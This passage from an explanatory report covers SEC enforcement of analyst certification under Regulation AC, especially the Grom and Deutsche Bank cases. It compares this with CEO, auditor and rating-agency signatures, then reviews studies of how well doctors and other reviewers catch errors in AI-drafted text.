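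In February 2016, almost four years after the report, Grom agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty and accept a one-year suspension from the securities industry. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to the trade publication Compliance Week. The suspension probably cost him more than the penalty. The SEC's *Regulation AC Supporting Statement* (2008) valued an analyst's time at $359 an hour, including bonuses and overhead, which comes to about $646,000 over the 1,800-hour working year it assumed.

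The charge rested on the certificate alone. The SEC did not have to show that Big Lots was a bad investment, that any client had lost money by following the rating, or that Grom despised the company as Blodget had despised InfoSpace. Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's director of enforcement, said that analysts "cannot express one view publicly and the opposite view privately". "Opposite" is a strong word for this case, since an analyst can think a share should drop from "buy" to "hold" without thinking badly of the company, but a gap of one step between the published rating and the analyst's own was enough for the charge.

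Grom's motive was unrelated to investment banking. Lofchie, in *SEC Sanctions Research Analyst for Reg AC Certification Violation*, pointed out that analysts need access to a company's managers for legitimate research, and their pay may depend partly on the access they arrange for their firm's customers. Deutsche Bank had joined the Global Research Analyst Settlement in 2004, but separating analysts from bankers does not stop an analyst from trying to please the companies he covers. The certificate applied whatever his reason for holding back the downgrade, which is the best evidence in the record that certification can do something the other safeguards cannot.

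### The case against Deutsche Bank

Eight months later, the SEC acted against the firm too. According to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Failed to Properly Safeguard Research Information* (2016), Deutsche Bank Securities agreed to pay $9.5 million. Its main failing was encouraging analysts to talk often with customers and its own traders without adequate procedures to stop them from passing on unpublished views. Analysts could do so in settings such as morning calls, "idea dinners" and non-deal road shows, where a company's executives meet investors without selling shares.

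The SEC also found that the firm had breached Regulation AC by issuing the Big Lots report with a rating that Grom did not believe. FindKnowDo's *Investment Bank Pays Fine for Failing to Safeguard Research Information* lists this finding among the "related charges". An NYU database records the $9.5 million as a single civil penalty, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it, if any, the firm paid because of the certificate.

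FindKnowDo notes that some analysts passed on short-term trading recommendations that were inconsistent with their published long-term ratings. The SEC treated this as a failure to protect information and did not accuse all of those analysts of false certification. An analyst can sincerely expect a share to fall this month and rise over the year, so private advice that contradicts public advice proves disbelief only if both concern the same question. Grom's remarks concerned the same question as his published rating, because they explained why he had left it unchanged.

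### Whether Grom was the first

A Compliance Week writer who had never covered Regulation AC found no earlier mention of it on the publication's website and asked the SEC about past cases. An SEC spokesman replied that Grom's was the first against an individual. He said the SEC had also brought at least one action under the rule against a firm, in April 2008, but apparently did not name the firm.

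Grom was the first individual the SEC charged under Regulation AC, but FINRA's predecessor had used the rule even earlier. In November 2006, it censured a small brokerage, Feldman Securities Group, and fined it $22,000 for several failings, including issuing some research reports without an analyst certificate.

Regulators also punished analysts' insincere recommendations before certificates existed, as in the January 2003 settlement with Robertson Stephens. *Research Analyst Regulation*, an SEC staff presentation, lists a 2006 fraud case against Paul Johnson, an analyst who issued "buy" recommendations he did not believe and failed to disclose that he had owned shares in a company since before it went public. Johnson appears to be the analyst in the Robertson Stephens case, so the two actions probably concern the same conduct.

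| Date | Person or firm | False statement or other failing | Proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | Robertson Stephens | Recommendations that its analyst did not believe | The analyst's private communications | Settled fraud action |
| 2006 | Paul Johnson | "Buy" ratings he did not believe, and undisclosed shares | Conflict with his privately held belief | Findings of fraud |
| November 2006 | Feldman Securities Group | No certificate in some reports | The reports themselves | Censure and $22,000 fine for several failings |
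| April 2008 | Unidentified firm | Breach of Regulation AC, details unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| February 2016 | Charles Grom | Certified a "buy" on Big Lots that he did not believe | His remarks on internal calls | $100,000 penalty and one-year suspension |
| October 2016 | Deutsche Bank Securities | Published the same Big Lots report | The same remarks | Censure and $9.5 million penalty, mainly for other failings |

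The SEC does not seem to have brought another case of this kind since 2016, so the certificate was the main charge once, against Grom, and an additional charge against Deutsche Bank and Feldman. In the Robertson Stephens and Johnson cases, the charge was fraud.

In a larger case from the same period, the research predated the rule, so the SEC had no certificate to use, but it could still punish the conduct. *BAS fined $26m for false research reporting* describes a settlement in which Bank of America's brokerage paid $26 million over fraudulent research and poor control of unpublished reports between January 1999 and December 2001. *Eliminating influence by and on the research analyst*, a survey of cases from 2007, attributes the problem to pressure from investment banking and trading.

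### What FINRA has punished instead

FINRA has disciplined many more analysts than the SEC has, but mostly for things other than false certificates. In 2008 the securities lawyer Bill Singer described "a dramatic increase, almost an explosion" in FINRA's cases about research. He said the two main concerns were analysts' personal trading and full disclosure of conflicts and rating criteria. In one of those cases, Charles Ronson paid $25,000 and accepted a suspension of 30 business days as a research analyst for not properly defining the ratings in his reports.

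The case of Jennifer Jordan, a former analyst at Wells Fargo Securities, followed the same pattern. A FINRA hearing panel found that she had not disclosed material conflicts of interest and her financial interests in a company she wrote about. Regulators can prove this kind of violation by comparing the report with account statements and other documents, without asking what the analyst believed.

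In one disciplinary case from those years that comes closer to the problem of AI drafts, the regulator suspended a man for two months and made him requalify for sending out a plagiarized report. Singer thought this too harsh compared with a 45-day suspension for unauthorized trades in a dead customer's account. The regulator did not have to prove that the man disbelieved the report, since a plagiarist may agree with every word he copies. But the case offers little help with AI drafts, because plagiarism means taking another author's work without credit, and a firm that buys an AI system normally has permission to use its text.

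FINRA's cases are also harder to count than the SEC's. A firm may settle several charges in one short document, and a missing certificate may be a single line in it, as in the Feldman settlement, so there may well be other small cases like it. A missing certificate is much easier to find than a false one, so even a long list of missing-certificate cases would be weak evidence of how often analysts sign views they do not hold.

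### One case in millions of certificates

When the SEC adopted Regulation AC, its staff used a range of 657,000 to 1,375,865 research reports a year. Over the 13 years from the rule's start to the Grom case, that makes between 8.5 million and 17.9 million reports, each with at least one certificate:

- 657,000 × 13 = 8,541,000
- 1,375,865 × 13 = 17,886,245

The SEC has publicly identified only one of these, Grom's, as a false statement of belief, although the 2008 case may have involved others. At the same rates, the total would be about 16 to 32 million by the end of 2026.

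The figures for reports are rough. The lower one came from Thomson Financial, a data company whose First Call service distributed brokers' research. The company told the SEC that 657,000 might be right for notes on US shares but excluded bond research, research on foreign shares and full-text reports. It first estimated the total including those at more than 2 million, then revised it to between 1.38 million and 1.54 million for 2001. The SEC staff used the bottom of that range and still suspected that it included duplicates.

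Later estimates are no more reliable. By 2008 the SEC was using 657,000 again. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2024) puts the figure for brokers at 847,000, assuming that 3,388 firms average 250 reports each. It also estimates that the country has 5,872 analysts, or fewer than two per firm, so many of those firms probably publish little or no research. The SEC adds another 614,500 reports by assuming that every investment adviser affiliated with a broker also averages 250, which it considers an overestimate.

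A report with two responsible analysts has two certificates, so counting both would raise the total. Leaving out reports that are exempt from the rule would lower it. None of these corrections would change the result much. Even if the true number of certificates were only a tenth of the lower estimate, the SEC would have punished about one in 850,000.

Counting analysts is more informative, because an analyst who lies about one company may repeat the lie in every update. If the number of analysts stayed near its 2003 level of 5,186, they worked roughly 67,000 years in total before the Grom case, and the SEC suspended one of them for a false certificate. At that rate, an analyst with a thirty-year career would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of a similar sanction.

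The risk of punishment is higher for an analyst who actually lies, but nobody knows by how much. If one analyst in a hundred knowingly signed a false certificate each year, there would have been about 670 cases over the 13 years, and the SEC punished one. If only one in ten thousand did, there would have been about seven cases, and the SEC would have punished about one in seven. A single sanction is consistent with either rate, so the number of sanctions cannot show how common false certificates are.

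### Why there are so few cases

Before 2016, the record showed no individual whom the SEC had punished under Regulation AC. This could mean that the rule works. A year's suspension is severe, and an analyst's career depends on a reputation for honesty, so fear of the consequences may be why analysts rarely lie. But people are usually deterred by penalties they think they might face, and before 2016 analysts had no example of the SEC punishing an individual under this rule.

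Analysts may also comply without fearing punishment, because avoiding a false certificate is often easy. An analyst who no longer favours a company can change the rating to "hold", add more warnings or ask to stop covering it. Other reforms of the early 2000s also removed some of the reasons to lie, since firms could no longer tie an analyst's pay to particular banking deals. Fewer analysts would then have wanted to publish a view they did not hold, even without a certificate.

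The third explanation, that regulators miss most false certificates, has more direct evidence. The SEC wrote in 2024, in the same words it had used in 2008, that the information it requires under Regulation AC "may be reviewed only pursuant to an investigation, not as a matter of routine". The SEC therefore compares a certificate with what the analyst said elsewhere only if somebody suspects the analyst or the firm is already under investigation for another reason. The Grom case may have come out of the SEC's wider investigation of Deutsche Bank, since that investigation concerned the kind of internal conversation in which Grom gave his reasons.

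Private lawsuits do not make up for what regulators miss, because Regulation AC gives investors no right to sue. An investor who bought Big Lots shares because of Grom's rating would have to bring an ordinary fraud claim and prove, among other things, that the false statement caused a loss. In many other areas of securities law, investors' lawyers search companies' internal messages and sometimes find evidence that regulators missed. They have much less reason to search analysts' messages for false certifications, since they cannot sue under Regulation AC.

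Regulators may also notice a false certificate but charge fraud, which carries heavier penalties, or undisclosed conflicts, which are easier to prove. Lofchie observed in his comment on the Grom case that FINRA's newer research rules give it more ways to sanction firms for this kind of conduct. A case brought under those rules might never mention the certificate.

A random audit could distinguish between these explanations better than the enforcement record can. A regulator could choose reports at random and compare each with the analyst's messages and recorded calls about the company. The sample would have to be large. Even if 2,000 reports yielded no contradictions, the regulator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 0.15%, which would still allow up to roughly 1,000 to 2,000 false certificates a year. The audit would also catch only analysts who had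 expressed their doubts in those messages or calls. Without such an audit, the record is compatible with both widespread honesty and widespread lying, and it gives firms no strong reason to expect that anyone will check.

### Certificates that chief executives sign

Chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies have had to sign certificates since 2002, and prosecutors and the SEC have used these much more. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, these officers certify that, to their knowledge, a financial report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They also certify several statements about the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate. Section 906 requires a second certificate and makes it a crime to knowingly sign a false one, punishable by up to 20 years in prison if the officer acted willfully.

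Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under section 906. HealthSouth, a hospital and rehabilitation company, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Several of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had carried it out and hidden it from him. In June 2005, a jury in Alabama acquitted him of every charge, including false certification.

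The verdict shows how ignorance can protect a signer. A chief executive who knows nothing of a fraud can truthfully certify that he knows of no false figures. Ignorance would not protect Ben in the same way, because he certified that he held the views in a report he had not read. In principle, Regulation AC is therefore stricter than section 906 with an ignorant signer, although no reported case has tested this.

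Civil cases are easier for the SEC to win. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit revived a lawsuit against two former officers of Basin Water, a water treatment company accused of reporting revenue improperly. The court held that the SEC's rule on officers' certificates requires them to be true, so the SEC can sue an officer for signing a false one as well as for signing none. The SEC had added that claim to allegations of accounting fraud, as it commonly does when it already has evidence that the accounts were wrong.

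The SEC's 2014 case against two officers of QSGI, a Florida company that resold computer equipment, relied much more heavily on the certificates. The SEC alleged that the officers concealed weaknesses in inventory controls from the company's auditors while certifying that they had disclosed all significant ones. It also alleged that management falsely reported that the chief executive, Marc Sherman, had taken part in assessing the controls. The former finance chief settled, and Sherman contested the charges.

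The allegation about Sherman's participation is the closest parallel to someone signing an AI draft they did not work on. Colleagues can testify about whether a person took part in an assessment, and calendars and emails may confirm it, so an investigator does not have to know what the person believed. An analyst's certificate can't be tested this way because it contains no statement that the analyst took part in the work.

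### The rating agencies' signed statement

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Since June 2015, SEC Rule 17g-7 has required them to publish a signed statement with each rating action. A person responsible for the rating must attest that no other business activity influenced it, that it was based solely on the merits of what the agency rated, and that it was an independent evaluation of the risks. Most agencies are paid by the borrowers they rate, and the SEC was addressing this problem, which is much like the one on Wall Street in the 1990s.

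The signer attests to independence and does not have to claim the rating as a personal view. This suits the agencies because a committee usually decides the rating, and a member may have voted against it. It also makes the attestation easier to sign for a rating that an AI system proposed. A signer with no opinion of the borrower could truthfully state that no business interest had influenced the system's rating, provided the agency's evaluation was real.

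The SEC's best-known cases against rating agencies since 2015 have mainly concerned conflicts of interest, internal controls and record keeping, and none has rested on a false attestation. In September 2024, for example, six agencies agreed to pay more than $49 million in total for failing to preserve electronic communications. That failure is serious for attestations because the missing messages may be the only evidence that a business interest influenced a rating. As with analysts' certificates, the lack of cases could mean that the signers are honest or that nobody has caught the dishonest ones.

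### Proving that nobody held the view

In every known case about whether an analyst disbelieved their own published views, the evidence came from what the analyst told others in private. Regulation AC has therefore worked best against analysts who were candid with colleagues. If Grom had kept his reasons to himself, the SEC would have had only his "buy" rating and his certificate, and could not have brought a case.

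An analyst who signs an AI draft without forming a view has no private view to reveal, but the AI system may supply other evidence. Many systems can store prompts, drafts and edits. If the records showed that an analyst opened a twelve-page draft for forty seconds before signing it, it would be hard to argue that the analyst held all the views in it. A prompt can be as revealing as an email. An analyst who asks for "a buy report on this retailer, because we are hosting its management next week" has left nearly the same evidence as Grom did. If the system first produced a "hold" and the analyst reran it until it produced a "buy", investigators would at least want to know why.

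Other entries would be ambiguous. An analyst who asks for the strongest argument against a share may doubt her view or may be testing one she holds firmly. An analyst who changes nothing in a draft may have thought about it for an hour and agreed. Even a file left open for an hour is weak evidence that the analyst reviewed it, since she may have been on the phone.

Investigators could also question the analyst under oath about the company and the reasons for the rating. This works best soon after publication. The SEC settled with Grom almost four years after his report. By then, an analyst who had never understood the argument could plausibly claim to have forgotten it.

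The records may not last that long either. The SEC treated communications about certificates as business records that firms must preserve for at least three years. Whether a prompt to an AI system counts as a communication is less clear, particularly if the analyst uses the system alone and doesn't send the result to anyone. Even where the duty was clear, Deutsche Bank could not assure the SEC that it had recovered all the relevant messages from its chat system.

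Given these difficulties, regulators may prefer to charge a passive signer with lacking a reasonable basis for the recommendation. They would need to show what the analyst checked and what a competent analyst should have checked, and there is more evidence of both than of what the analyst believed. Clara, who checked nothing, could lose such a case even if her certificate was true. The firm could argue that its testing of the system supplied the basis, and investigators would then have to examine the system as well as the analyst.

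## Whether having to sign changes what people do

Regulators rarely punish false certificates, but the certificate could still be useful if signing makes analysts check the basis for their recommendations more carefully. The SEC predicted in 2003 that it would, and also expected investors to trust research more and markets to become more liquid. It asked the public how to measure these benefits but received no answers.

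Three commenters doubted the rule's benefits, two of them for very different reasons. NASAA (2002), the association of state securities regulators, pointed out that lying about one's opinion of a security was already fraud. It expected that making an untruthful analyst certify that he was telling the truth would have "little or no" preventive effect, and suggested that heads of firms might instead certify that they had never paid for favorable reports. Thomson Financial (2002) mainly objected that the rule would cover affiliates that had nothing to do with investment banking. The SEC then reduced this problem by narrowing the rule.

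NASAA was probably right about liars, since someone willing to lie in a report will also lie in the certificate. But the SEC's prediction also covered honest analysts who might be careless, and they matter more when an AI system writes the draft. An honest analyst who has to certify a recommendation may reread a weak paragraph. Studies of analysts, chief executives and auditors offer some evidence on whether people who have to sign take this kind of care.

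### Analysts before and after the reforms

The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* describes a study by Brad Barber and three colleagues of 438,000 recommendations from 463 banks and brokerage firms. Upgrades to "buy" from the brokers that gave the fewest "buy" ratings earned about half a percentage point a month more than upgrades from the brokers that gave the most. The share of "buy" ratings had been falling since mid-2000, which Barber's team partly attributed to the rule that made firms publish the distribution of their ratings.

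This is weak evidence about the certificate's effect. According to LeCompte, who reviews investment research, the data run from January 1996 to June 2003, ending less than three months after Regulation AC took effect. The fall in "buy" ratings also began two years before the SEC proposed the rule, when the internet boom was ending and analysts had other reasons to become gloomier.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) covers a longer period after the reforms. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, but neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative, and recommendations as a whole became less informative. If certification had made analysts examine their grounds more carefully, one would expect recommendations as a whole to have become more informative. However, many firms switched from five ratings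 to three in the same period. This could have made ratings less informative however carefully analysts worked, because they had to give the same rating to shares of quite different merit.

Other evidence is more favorable to the reforms. GAO reviewed the research in 2012 and concluded that the settlement and the industry's rules were generally associated with better recommendations. However, Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a later study of analysts' top picks, in which recommendations improved for institutional investors but not for retail investors. *Brokers' Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations* (2013), which covers 50 large brokers from 2003 to 2011, found that the share of "buy" ratings was rising again, although analysts were signing certificates throughout those years.

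None of these studies can isolate the effect of the certificate, because the industry's rules, Regulation AC and the global settlement all arrived within a year. *Did Regulation Fair Disclosure, SOX, and Other Analyst Regulations Reduce Security Mispricing?* groups Regulation AC with the settlement and the two sets of industry rules. An earlier version of Kadan and colleagues' paper lists only the settlement and the two sets of industry rules as the regulations it studies.

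Guan, Lu and Wong (2012), in *Conflict-of-Interest Reforms and Investment Bank Analysts' Research Biases*, compared analysts' optimism across types of firm before the reforms and in 2004–2007. This kind of comparison can help isolate the effect of the settlement, which bound only twelve firms. It helps less with Regulation AC, which applied to nearly all brokers at once and left few uncertified analysts to compare with.

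Bond research offers a better test of whether signing matters, because Regulation AC covered bonds from the start, whereas the industry's 2002 rules covered only shares. A researcher could check whether bond analysts' recommendations became more accurate after April 2003, preferably at firms outside the settlement. An improvement there would be much stronger evidence for the SEC's prediction than anything in the studies of share ratings.

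### Chief executives who swore to their accounts

In June 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to certify their recent accounts under oath or explain why they could not. Of the 688 companies with an August 14 deadline, more than 95% certified in time, and the rest were already bankrupt or in well-known accounting trouble.

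The order let researchers observe how investors reacted to a signature. They used event studies, which estimate how a share normally moves with the market and measure how far it departs from that on the day of the event. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, examined the 688 companies and found no significant price reaction for those that certified or for those that failed to. They concluded that investors already knew which companies had reliable accounts.

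*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) reached the opposite conclusion about the same order. It found that the shares of certifying companies rose on average, with larger gains at companies that were under investigation, had used the auditor Arthur Andersen (which collapsed after the Enron scandal) or booked revenue aggressively. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices also suggested that investors now felt at less of a disadvantage to insiders.

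Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 40 banking companies, whose loans and trading positions are hard for outsiders to value. On the day each company certified, its shares gained an average of 0.2% to 0.3% beyond their normal pattern, which could easily have been chance. But when the first two certified on July 31, their shares rose by more than 2%, and shares in companies that had not yet signed rose too. Hirtle reasoned that investors expected the rest to certify too. Together, the July 31 gain and the gain on each company's own date came to about 0.85% to 1%. The 25 next-largest banking companies, which did not have to certify, showed no significant gain on those dates.

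That comparison makes it less likely that other banking news caused the rise. But the sample is small, and the result depends on the assumption that certification raised the share prices of companies whose chief executives had not yet signed.

The pattern across the studies is plausible, since a signature can reassure investors about a company they distrust or cannot easily assess but adds little where they are already confident. Investors may also give more weight to a signer with more to lose, as Zhang and Wiersema (2009) found larger gains where the chief executive owned more of the company's shares and sat on more outside boards.

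All of this concerns what investors believed. A share price can rise because investors see that a chief executive is willing to swear to the accounts, even if he checked nothing extra before signing. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) comes closer to measuring conduct. Companies that chose to include a certificate were less likely to inflate their earnings through accounting choices. But companies with honest accounts have less to fear from signing, so their honesty may explain why they signed.

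### Auditors who sign and auditors who are only named

Studies of auditors bear most directly on the SEC's prediction because they measure the work itself. One partner at the accounting firm leads each company's audit. In the United Kingdom, that partner has had to sign the audit report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the last year before audit partners had to sign with the first year after. They looked at accruals, the revenues and costs that a company records at a different time from the cash, because unusually large ones can mean that managers are shaping the profit figure. Unusually large accruals fell, and fewer companies met an earnings threshold that managers like to reach. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which state a reservation about the accounts,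 and reported earnings became more informative. Audit fees also rose. Comparisons with companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe generally supported the finding that audits had improved.

Posner, in *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, relays the researchers' explanation of how a signature might have this effect. A partner who feels more answerable may order more work, look for better evidence, take more care or insist on more cautious accounts. The higher fees fit this explanation, although partners may also have charged more for the personal risk. The rule also arrived during a financial crisis, which gave auditors everywhere another reason for caution. Comparisons with companies in other countries only partly control for this, because the crisis did not affect every country in the same way.

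Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, studied the same kind of signature requirement in the Netherlands, where partners had no tradition of signing personally. They compared Dutch audits from before and after the change, and also with British audits, and found no substantial change in quality. A personal signature therefore does not reliably improve audits, even when the law requires one.

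The United States chose a weaker rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies, suggested in 2009 that partners sign their own names. Accounting firms objected that this would expose partners to lawsuits without improving audits. Under the rule that took effect on January 31, 2017, the partner still signs only the firm's name. The firm names the partner in a separate document, Form AP, which it files with the PCAOB up to 35 days after the audit report appears in an SEC filing.

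Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the rule's first year. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared the same companies before and after the rule and also found that several measures of quality rose, but they doubted that the rule was the cause, since audits might have been improving anyway.

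To find out, they used companies that the rule should have affected much less as a comparison. One group had already identified their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and kept the recording or transcript on their websites. If audits improved by five points where the partner was newly named and by four where the partner was already public, only one point could be attributed to the rule. A second comparison group was companies whose audit reports came out shortly before the rule took effect.

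With these comparisons, eight of the nine measures of quality showed no statistically significant effect. The exception was that companies recognized bad news in their earnings sooner relative to good news. Fees rose by about 4% compared with companies that had already named their partners, but the change was not statistically significant compared with the other group. The estimates for the eight measures ruled out effects larger than a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ). A modest improvement is still possible, as is one that takes more than a year to appear.

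Investors did not seem to find the names useful either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) cites early research that found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared.

If Cunningham and colleagues had only compared one year with the next, they could have credited the naming rule with an improvement. Research on analysts has the same weakness when it compares their recommendations before and after 2003, and far more was changing at once that year.

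Several differences could explain why the British rule seemed to work and the American one did not. British partners sign the report that investors read, while American partners are named in Form AP, which few investors open. Accounting firms worried much less about lawsuits once the PCAOB moved the partner's name out of the report, which suggests that Form AP added little personal risk. American partners already faced PCAOB inspections and a greater threat of lawsuits than British partners, so they may have had less room to become more careful. The research methods may also explain part of the difference, since Cunningham and colleagues had a comparison group within the same country and Carcello and Li did not. The Dutch result makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to signing rather than being named.

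### Signing at the top of the form

When the PCAOB first considered requiring a signature, it argued that "the act of signing itself" has psychological effects, apart from any legal risk. A famous group of experiments seemed to show that such effects could be large. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people are more honest if they sign a declaration before filling in a form rather than after.

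In one of the paper's laboratory experiments, 101 people solved puzzles for money and reported their earnings on a mock tax form. According to the paper, 37% of those who signed at the top overstated their earnings, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who did not sign. The paper also reported a field experiment in which a car insurer asked customers for their odometer readings on forms covering about 13,500 policies. Customers had a reason to report too little, because higher mileage can mean a higher premium. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 10% more than those who signed at the bottom.

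In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues, Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, withdrew their support for the idea. Five new experiments had shown no benefit from signing first. The researchers then repeated the laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, about twelve times the original number, and again found no benefit. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had very different mileages before the experiment began, which is extremely unlikely if an insurer assigns thousands of customers at random.

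The researchers published the insurance data, and in August 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioral scientists, presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated them. The distances driven were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none higher, whereas real drivers cluster around a typical distance and a few drive much farther. The journal retracted the paper that September. In 2023 Data Colada also reported signs of tampering in the laboratory experiment's data.

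This story is mainly about where on the form to sign, though people sometimes take it as proof that signatures do nothing. The large replication compared people who signed first with people who signed last, so it cannot show whether either group was more honest than people who never signed. It does remove the best-known evidence that signing by itself has a strong moral effect. A brokerage firm that had its analysts sign a promise of honesty before they opened an AI draft would have no good reason to expect better reviews.

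### Penalties, visible names and required work

Having to sign could change what people do because it exposes them to punishment, makes their name public or requires them to do some work first. None of these studies varied one of the three factors while holding the others fixed, so the evidence for each is indirect.

The evidence that being publicly named is enough to change what people do is weak. If it were enough, partners whom Form AP named for the first time should have improved more than those whom companies had already introduced to shareholders, and on most measures they did not. Regulation AC offers even less support, because analysts' names usually appeared on their reports before 2003, so readers already knew whom to blame without the certificate.

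The evidence for penalties is somewhat better. The accounting firms most strongly opposed a signature on the report, where they thought the legal risk was greatest, and the audits that seemed to improve were in a country that requires that signature. But the analyst's certificate added little to the existing penalties for lying, and the SEC has punished only one analyst for a false certificate. The rule did create a separate violation that the SEC can charge without proving fraud, but an analyst who has never heard of a case probably doesn't know that.

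The work people do before signing looks like the most promising explanation. In the British study, audit fees rose along with audit quality, as one would expect if partners were doing more work. The certificates that chief executives sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cover internal controls as well as accounts, so an officer who wants to sign truthfully has to find out whether the controls work. Hirtle suggested that the need to validate accounts could improve a company's controls. An analyst's certificate, by contrast, does not mention any check.

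Extra work also helps only if the person can do it well. Carcello and Li cite an experiment by Tan and Kao in which accountability improved performance only when auditors had both the knowledge and the problem-solving ability for the task. An analyst who is new to a company may therefore gain little from spending another hour on an AI draft.

Having to sign could matter more when an AI writes the draft than it did in these studies. The audit partners had led the audits they signed, and the analysts of 2003 had mostly done their own research, so signing could make them only a little more careful. An analyst who receives a finished draft may have done almost no research yet, so if having to sign makes that analyst open the company's filings even once, that could be a bigger change. But an analyst like Clara, who found the draft convincing, can sign honestly without opening them.

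## Whether reviewers catch errors in AI drafts and keep their own judgement

Even an analyst who opens the company's filings may miss an error in the draft, or may read the filings already convinced by the draft's argument. To avoid both problems, the analyst needs to be able to find errors and to hold a view that doesn't simply come from the draft. These abilities are separate. Someone with a firm opinion of the company, for example, may agree with the rating and skim past a wrong interest rate. Researchers have tested both abilities, though mostly on doctors, students and volunteers recruited online.

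### Doctors who approved faulty messages

The experiment most similar to signing an AI draft involved doctors' replies to patients. Some US health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and a doctor then edits and sends the drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors.

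On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four faulty drafts was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 70% that they were accurate.

According to epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. If that range is the share of doctors who left each draft unedited, seven to nine of the 20 changed nothing, and at least four others must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A supervisor who saw only that those others had made changes might have concluded that they had reviewed the text properly.

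The study was small, and no real patient depended on the replies. It also had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show whether the approved drafts were worse than what the doctors would have written themselves.

Doctors seem to be choosier in real hospitals. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all the ones they sent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City used 19.4% of the drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafts can add editing work.

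These figures show that doctors often reject or change drafts, but not how many errors they catch. A doctor who rejects a draft also loses little time, because a short reply takes only a few minutes to write. An analyst who rejects a twelve-page report may need days to replace it, and so has a much stronger reason to find the draft acceptable.

### Training, experience and errors that are hard to check

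Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available. Teaching people how AI systems go wrong might reduce this bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of such training, including practice in evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

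Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group that received the flawed advice without the training, so the training may have helped, but it did not remove the problem.

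Job experience helps more, at least in reading mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong.

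A small simulation with radiology residents who received risk estimates from a language model found an even stronger effect of training level, but *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* says the result needs to be confirmed in larger groups.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify independently. Reviewers may therefore defer more on the most important parts of a research report, such as the judgment that a company deserves a price of 20 times its earnings, because those parts are hard to verify.

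None of these medical tasks closely resembles approving a long argument. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies of overreliance mainly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. It seems plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

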